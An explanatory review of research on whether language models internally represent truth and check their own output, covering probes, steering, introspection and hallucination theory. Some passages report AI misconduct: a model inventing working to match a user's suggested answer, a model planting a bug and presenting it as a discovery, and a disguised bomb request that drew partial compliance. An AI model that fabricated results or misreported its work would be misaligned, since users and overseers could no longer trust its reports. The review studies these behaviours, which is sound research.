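Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do other properties. A probe for what most people would answer could give one answer a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0 on every question, and still be wrong wherever most people are wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that the most prominent feature left after the averaging step need not be knowledge.

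In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark again used labelled statements and the difference of means to find directions that separate true statements from false ones. These directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures, and they concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

Poulis and colleagues show that the negation problem depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On sentences with "not", their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they gave the false statement the higher score in almost every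 pair.

As in the toy model, there were two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the stable one dominated in the middle and later layers, where the probes also worked on negated sentences.

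For sentences of this form, the reversing direction only has to record whether the city and the country belong together, which the model could get from word associations. The stable direction depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, so it is some of the best evidence that a model represents something closer to truth than plausibility, at least for facts this simple.

### Truth directions that don't transfer

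Truth directions generalize much less well when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the five-city statements were true, but mostly not along the direction that worked for two cities.

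The same happened with arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Some of these failures may occur simply because the model can't do the sum without writing out the steps. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The model therefore seems to represent correctness more uniformly across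 subjects when the prompt asks for an evaluation.

Researchers who want to catch errors usually probe a model's own answers instead of statements that somebody else wrote. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that the activations contain more information about errors than earlier work had suggested, and that the signal is strongest at the tokens that give the exact answer. Probes could also predict what type of error a model would make. However, a probe trained on one task worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, so the paper calls information about truthfulness "skill-specific". A probe that works well on trivia questions could therefore fail without warning on a different kind of task.

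### Do models encode more than they say?

If a probe can detect that an answer is wrong, the model may contain a better answer than the one it gave. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, score every answer with some method, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

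A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. The definition compares answers to the same question, so a method can't do well just by recognising easy questions.

The example question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored six possible answers using Gemma 2 9B. The scores in the second column come from asking the model whether each answer is correct and reading the probability it assigns to "True".

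| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

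Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. This gap is relative (a method that ranks 70% of pairs correctly is 40% better than one that ranks 50% correctly), so it doesn't mean that 40% of what models have learned is hidden. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

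On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The model's confidence can't easily explain this, because the model gave the right answers very little probability. These cases are good evidence that the activations can contain a fact that the model almost never writes.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

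The probe also had an advantage over the output-based scores because only the probe learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues kept any subject or answer from appearing in both the training and test questions, so the probe can't have picked up the answers in training. But it could have learned which features of the activations to rely on for this type of question, so some of the gap may come from that training. The small gaps for Llama and Qwen also suggest that asking a model to check an answer can reveal much of what a probe finds.

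*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for economic statistics. Linear models trained on the activations with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers. In some tests the linear models had no labels for the statistic they were estimating, so they couldn't have learned its typical values from the examples.

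### Recall or truth?

The most serious challenge to truth probes is false answers that come from real associations. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average right answer did, they called it an associated error. The rest were unassociated errors, such as a guess at the birthplace of someone the model has learned almost nothing about.

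They then trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

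The detectors are good at identifying whether the model is recalling something about the subject, but poor at identifying whether what it recalls is right. The page-view count in the bottom row uses no information from the model, yet it finds unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do.

Cheang and colleagues found the same difference when they trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

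Associated errors resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for depending heavily on the subject's name. But the two also looked alike in ways the selection didn't guarantee, such as the strength of the activations at the name. Associated errors made up about 16% of all errors and about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects. A probe that detects recall can therefore catch most wrong answers in a test like this one, but it tends to miss a larger share of those about well-known subjects, which readers may be least likely to check.

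These results are compatible with hidden knowledge, partly because the studies read the activations at different moments. Much of Cheang and colleagues' analysis concerns the moment just before the model names an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found that their probe's AUROC was 0.741 at the end of a candidate answer and 0.812 after the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. So some of the signal appears only when the model has to evaluate the answer.

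### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked where the information in an error probe comes from. They trained probes on the answers of 12 models and then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". This changed the probe's classification of some answers but not others. For the answers whose classification stayed the same, the probe's output hardly changed even when they deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer.

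The first kind of signal was more common for popular subjects and questions the model answered well, and the second for obscure subjects. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that the activations differ depending on whether the model has something to recall.

The second kind of signal can't fully test whether an answer is true, because it ignores the question. "Columbia" is the capital of South Carolina but not of Ohio, so a probe that gives the same result for both questions will be wrong about one of them. The probe may be responding to how plausible the answer sounds. It may also be responding to other claims in the answer, since the models often wrote whole sentences about the city.

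Treating the two kinds of answer separately improved detection. On one set of questions, Luo and colleagues' best method raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.70 to 0.79. Asking the same model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56 across the four sets of questions, close to chance. Asking worked better than any other output-based score in Gekhman and colleagues' study, but they used models trained to follow instructions, unlike the Llama-3-8B that Luo and colleagues tested.

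### Can another model's activations do the same job?

If a probe reads something private to a model, such as whether it has recalled a fact, the activations of a different model should be less useful. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. They gave two models the same questions and trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the first model would answer correctly.

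On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally had no clear advantage over the other model's in predicting whether its answer was correct. One reason is that the models tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe can therefore predict one model's success from how hard the question is, or from whether the other model has the answer. Names and nouns alone accounted for much of the probes' accuracy on factual questions.

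Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now did better in every comparison, but only by about 5% of the distance between the other model's score and a perfect one. On mathematical questions, they had no advantage.

Choosing these questions may exaggerate even the small gap. If the other model's activations show that it can recall the answer, the first model must have got the question wrong, so the second probe's best clue is misleading. The gap is still evidence that each model's activations contain some information about what that model can recall. This would also explain why the gap is missing in mathematics, where success depends more on the structure of the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

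These probes read only the question, before the model had written anything, so they can show whether the model is likely to succeed but can't check a particular answer.

### How much of the signal is confidence?

Models tend to give right answers more probability than wrong ones, so a model's output already helps predict whether an answer is right. An error probe is useful only if it improves on that prediction. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Probes on the output could not recover the rest, and how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

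A model's activations often add little to what its outputs already reveal about its errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined the activations of a Qwen and a Llama model with information from their outputs. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.004 or less because the output-based method was already close to perfect.

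*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe of a model's activations predicts correctness better than simple features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The activations improved predictions by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise. The paper offers a good explanation for why correctness is hard to find. The model's activations must encode a decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision, but correctness is a relation between an answer and the world "that the model need not represent".

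A model's activations can still indicate whether a claim is true. If the model learned accurate information in training, comparing the claim with that information will usually show whether it is correct, but the comparison can't reveal errors in what the model learned.

### Steering along a truth direction

Steering tests show whether a direction in a model's activations affects its answers. Jang and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from answers that were right or wrong according to benchmark labels. They added it to the activations at an intermediate layer while the model judged whether a proposed answer was correct. When the options were "Yes" and "No", each unit added raised the log odds of "Yes" over "No" by 2.39, which multiplies the odds by about 11. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

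A direction that merely made the word "Yes" more likely would pass this test too, so the results for other answer formats are important. When A meant "correct" and B meant "incorrect", the shift towards "correct" was 1.30. When the letters had the opposite meanings, it was 0.46. Suppose the direction adds a push j towards "correct" and a push a towards the letter A:

j + a = 1.30 and j − a = 0.46, so j = 0.88 and a = 0.42

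On this rough calculation, about a third of the effect in the first format comes from a preference for the letter. The rest comes from a push towards judging the answer correct, whichever letter means "correct".

Jang and colleagues also found that a probe can fail because of how the model has to express its judgement. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.815 when the model was asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.650 when it was asked whether the answer was incorrect. To find out why, they varied the instructions while keeping the question and answer the same, and found that the activations typically changed along about eight directions. Removing these directions from the probe raised its AUROC on the negated question to 0.802, compared with 0.665 for the model's own verdicts.

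The same correction raised the AUROC under negation from 0.480 to 0.891 for judgements of whether a response was safe. So when a truth direction doesn't transfer to a new prompt, the model's internal states may still contain the judgement, mixed with information about how to report it.

In these experiments, adding the direction pushes a model towards "correct" whether or not the answer is right. This shows that the direction influences a model's output when it is prompted for a verdict, but not that the direction represents truth. If a model's associations favour Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its judgement may favour Chicago too, and a probe that read this judgement perfectly would repeat the mistake.

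## Does a model check its words against what it knows as it writes?

Language models have no built-in step that compares a sentence with a record of facts before the reader sees it. Their layers can learn to make comparisons, and experiments have found a few, such as comparisons with a target number in the prompt or with the word the model was about to write. These comparisons are narrow, and none is a routine check of whether what the model writes is true.

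### How the next word is produced

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is". The network's last layer gives every token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

A program then picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. If "Canberra" gets a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 25%, a program that picks at random in these proportions will write "Sydney" a quarter of the time, even though the network gave "Canberra", the right answer, a higher probability. The pick happens after the last layer has finished, so the network can react to it only on the next run, when "Sydney" is already part of the text. The loop can't delete words, only add more, such as "sorry, I meant Canberra". Models that reason in writing can make such corrections before they give a final answer, but they use the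 same loop.

No step in this loop tests whether the sentence is true. However, a great deal happens inside the network before it produces the scores, and training favours any computation that improves the predictions. A network could therefore learn to compare a statement with what it has stored. To count as a check, this would need four parts:

- a candidate statement
- information about the same matter that doesn't depend on the candidate
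- a comparison between the two
- an effect of the comparison on what the model writes

How useful a check is depends largely on whether it uses information separate from what produced the answer. If 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, a check that uses separate information and misses 20% of errors would let two through. A check that relies on the same mistaken association that produced the wrong answers might miss 90% and let nine through.

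Sometimes a model can't check a word until after it has written it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model assembled the word from separate letters without first representing the whole word internally. It began to comply and refused only at the start of its second sentence, after its own text had spelled out the request. When the researchers activated the concept of making a bomb as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately. The model was checking for harm rather than truth, but the example shows that a model can react too late to a problem in its own text.

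### Recognising a name

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. They broke its activations into features, which are components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and followed how the features raise or lower one another. Features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, and a familiar one suppresses them. In simplified form:

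tendency to decline = default + signal for an unfamiliar name − signal for a familiar name

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a sports figure of that name, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Suppressing those features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

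A model can give a false answer when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

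This mechanism uses the familiarity of a name to determine whether the model attempts an answer, but it doesn't check whether the answer is right. The signal for "Karpathy" is present before the model has produced a title, so it can't distinguish the papers Karpathy wrote from the ones he didn't.

The account is also incomplete. The researchers often needed edits much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

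Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film. Adjusting these components could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. They had found the components in the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal. Their early evidence also suggests that these components disrupt the attention heads that carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. If so, the signal affects which facts the model retrieves as well as whether it refuses.

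Both results fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that a model's internal states show whether it is recalling something much better than they show whether what it recalls is true.

### Asking a model whether it is right

Asking a model to judge its own answer gives it a candidate answer to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, summarises two findings from an influential early study by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Larger models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers were fairly well calibrated if the options came in the right format, and further training could teach models to predict whether they would know an answer.

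A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives answers a probability of 70%. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can catch its errors. A model that gave every answer a probability of 70%, and got 70% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. A further weakness of predicting success from the question alone is that it requires no candidate answer. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about it, so a model may estimate what it knows without consulting those facts.

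In the studies of truth signals, asking models to judge a given answer produced results close to chance in some cases and better than any other score based on the output in others. More recent models can reject some false statements that appear in their own replies. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) wrote the beginning of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply and had the model continue. Some of these openings stated a plain factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country. Others attributed an obviously wrong preference to somebody, for example by saying that a cost-of-living campaigner wanted to raise food prices. Across both kinds of error, the model argued for the inserted error only 3% of the time. In nearly every other case, it corrected the error or ended its turn.

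Here a candidate contradicts information the model holds, and the conflict apparently changes the output. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can check a statement in its own reply. But if the model ends its turn, the error stays uncorrected, and the 3% figure doesn't show how often that happened. The test also used errors the model would be unlikely to make, for which it has the right answer readily available. When the model makes its own errors, the information it would use for the check may be wrong too.

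### Rechecking in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, often with remarks such as "wait, let me check that". Later text in these workings can test each intermediate answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a probe trained on such models' activations could predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, and that the probe's confidence was well calibrated. Using the probe to stop the reasoning early significantly reduced the number of tokens the models needed.

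The models used this signal less than they could have. They often kept rechecking after reaching a right answer, even when the probe rated it very likely to be correct. The experiment therefore shows that the models contain information about correctness, but part of the effect came from the program that stopped the reasoning. The probe may also have detected an easy problem or a tidy derivation rather than the result of a comparison.

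Needless rechecking can do harm as well as waste tokens. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that rechecking corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, then rechecks them all, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 4, so its accuracy rises by 2 points. If it spoils 10% of the right ones instead, it loses 8 points and its accuracy falls by 2, even though it corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The more accurate a model is at first, the more the result depends on how often it spoils right answers. Readers can't work out either rate if a report gives only the accuracy before and after rechecking.

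Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for the mechanism at work when a model visibly rechecks its work. They trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the model might try 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, reject it and then find 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. They followed the training recipe for DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, and the resulting model laid out its working so regularly that they could locate the point where it verified an answer.

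Lee and colleagues found weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect", and attention heads that attend to the preceding token and do most of the verification. Disabling as few as three heads could stop the model from verifying its answers. The researchers describe these heads as a necessary part of what may be a larger circuit. They found similar components in the original model and in a general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 model.

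The puzzle has all four parts of a check. The candidate is the result of the sum, the independent information is the target, and the comparison between them determines whether the model declares success or continues. But because the target is written in the prompt, checking that 22 isn't 26 requires no stored facts about the world. We can't tell from the puzzle whether the same heads would help a model notice that it had given the wrong year for a battle.

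A written check can also be fake. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and then multiplying it by 5. They told the model that the user had worked out an answer of 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The working appeared to confirm the user's answer but was derived from it. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one. But on a problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model always computed 8, whatever answer the user suggested. It sometimes second-guessed itself, but this never led it to a wrong result.

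### Telling its own words from inserted ones

Lindsey tested whether models compare a word in their reply with what they were about to write. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident.

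To find out what this judgement depended on, Lindsey computed a direction for "bread" from the model's activations. Adding this direction while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted word, made the model more likely to accept "bread" as intended. Its response also included a made-up reason for having thought of bread. Adding a direction for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" direction after the inserted word, didn't have the same effect.

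The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, as well as the visible text, when it judges whether a word was its own. The experiment includes a candidate, separate information, a comparison and an effect, but the model compares the word with its earlier plan rather than with the facts. A model that had planned to name Sydney as the capital of Australia would presumably accept "Sydney" as intended.

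In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might have inserted a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an insertion, though their false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The inserted directions didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

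The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it gave positive answers 20% of the time without an insertion and 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the inserted concept.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also report moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and found that detection was strongest when a model responded as the assistant it had been trained to be. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test in large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong, but they often named the wrong concept. A general signal that something is unusual would be a poor substitute for a fact-check, which needs the content of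 the statement. Such a signal could flag the many true statements that are surprising and miss false ones that aren't, including those that people believe most readily.

### What a model can report and what it uses

A check can work only with information that the part of the network making the comparison can reach. Gurnee and colleagues studied which information a model can report and reason with. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the vocabulary a score at a given layer:

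scores ≈ W × J × activations

J is the average effect, across 1,000 prompts, of that layer's activations on the last layer's activations at the same position and later ones. W converts the last layer's activations into scores for words. The result is a list of words that the current activations tend to make the model write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these words can describe. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

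The J-space often contains intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model can also hold a word well before writing it. When the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the word it later used for the rhyme, and swapping that word changed earlier words in the line. So a model could, in principle, check some candidate words before writing them.

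But a model doesn't always write from the same information that it reports. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and had it either continue them or say how long a line was. For one passage, it answered 46 characters. They then altered the J-space so that every number in the forties became one in the sixties. The model now answered 65, but it still broke the lines in the right place when it continued the passage. Similarly, when they changed Spanish to French in the J-space, the model called a Spanish passage French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

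A model asked about its own text can therefore give an answer that contradicts what it did when writing. Some comparisons also don't need the J-space. When "Spanish" was changed to "French" there, the model still detected a French sentence interrupting a Spanish passage. So the absence of words like "wrong" from the lens doesn't prove that no check took place.

Removing the most active J-space contents reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or extracting facts from a passage. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's short research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The removal harmed the model's ability to solve maths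 problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could look up intermediate results in its own text.

When Gurnee and colleagues inserted factual errors into Sonnet 4.5's replies, words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were common in the J-space just after the error. This suggests that the model was comparing the text with what it knew. But they didn't test whether removing these words from the J-space stopped the corrections, so they haven't shown that the signal causes them. In another version, the inserted text chose an option that the model had earlier rejected on a question with no agreed answer. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases, so an internal sign of conflict is not enough to change what a model writes.

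The lens is limited as evidence about fact-checking because it identifies only concepts with single-token names and lists words without showing how they are connected. A list with "Australia", "capital", "Sydney" and "Canberra" would be the same whether the model represented Canberra or Sydney as the capital. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the research, distinguish between making information widely available and self-monitoring, which includes detecting one's own errors. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they see strong parallels for wide availability but only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open model.

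A model can also represent that something is false and write it anyway. During testing, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one itself and decided to present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the J-space as it did so. Better checking wouldn't have prevented this, because the model already had the relevant information.

Gurnee and colleagues found that training can change what a model does with such information. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then gave it 27 records of work in which an agent had planted a bug, and asked for a progress report without requesting a reflection. On a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 presents the bug as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection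 raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The training made the model more candid about a fabrication already recorded in its prompt, which is a different task from discovering an error that nobody has pointed out.

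## Why do capable models make basic errors, and what do outside checks change?

A capable model can make a basic error because it never learned a fact, because the input hides the fact, or because the network encodes the fact without using it. It may also give a habitual answer without comparing it with the question. By late 2026, the best models answer nearly all elementary questions correctly on a single try, and most of the errors researchers still find involve images. Outside checks such as a web search, a program or a proof checker can catch errors that a model can't detect from its own activations, but each check catches errors only in what it compares.

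### Missing facts, hidden letters and changed riddles

Some facts are too rare for a model to learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the large open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

A model can get a fact wrong even when it has learned it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and separated facts a model had not encoded from facts it had encoded but failed to recall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, they still failed on 11% to 12%.

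Miscounting letters was the best-known basic error of older chatbots. A model reads tokens, so the word DEEPSEEK may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, and the labels for these tokens don't reveal their spelling. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word contains two or three Ds, and answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as seven. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer by spelling the word out first, which gave each letter its own token.

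*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading chatbots could say how many Rs are in "strawberry", but could still answer wrongly after small changes, such as an extra R in the word. The evidence is a few screenshots, some of which suggest that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

Models can recover more about the letters in a token than these errors suggest. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on words containing one, two or three copies of a letter. The models did about as well as guessing (33%), and the base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Yet at most layers, linear probes could read the correct count at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy, even for words outside the probes' training data. Probe accuracy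 was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information didn't reach that point.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and that late layers then suppress it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models encode the letters. The probes learned to count from thousands of labelled words, but the models' later layers may never have learned to extract the count. Datta and colleagues also traced the rise of the wrong answer only in cases where the model ended up wrong, so a rise had to appear somewhere. A late layer that always pushes towards 1 would make the right answer less likely whenever that answer is 2 or 3, even if the model had not counted the letters.

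*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives a better example of a model encoding information it doesn't use. Small Llama and Qwen models miscount how often a word repeats in a list, although probes can read the right count almost perfectly at the layers where the wrong answer forms. The probes alone would be weak evidence, because the list's length can reveal the count. But Venkatesh found an MLP late in the network that replaces the count with a fixed wrong number, and disabling it changed the model's answer. That MLP wasn't active for lists of repeated digits.

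Sometimes the prompt contains everything a model needs, but nothing leads the model to check it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) attributes 8% of the wrong answers in its tests to a model treating a changed question as the familiar one or accepting a false premise. For example, a model may give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the prompt has changed its key condition. People make this kind of mistake too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

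The illegal queen move ChatGPT made in Gary Marcus's example looks similar, but the model may also have lost track of the board. The answer alone rarely shows which of several possible causes led to an error.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements would appear even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof links writing statements to sorting them. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training distribution and half plausible false ones chosen at random. Any language model can sort this mixture, because it assigns each statement a probability. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Then

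share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Ordinary training tends to make δ small.

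The proof considers the two ways sorting can go wrong. If a false statement falls above the threshold, its probability is more than 1/E, so the model will sometimes write it. If true statements fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must still give statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The few true statements there can account for very little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

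Take a person whose birthday the model has had no chance to learn. The best it can do is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The sorter rejects all of them, including the right one, and so gets half of the mixture wrong. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the formula gives

2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

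A date chosen at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

This result shows that a model that rarely writes false statements must also be good at telling them from true ones, but it doesn't show that being able to recognise false statements would stop a model from writing them. The model also sorts statements using the same probabilities that produce its text, so the sorting doesn't provide the separate information that a useful check needs.

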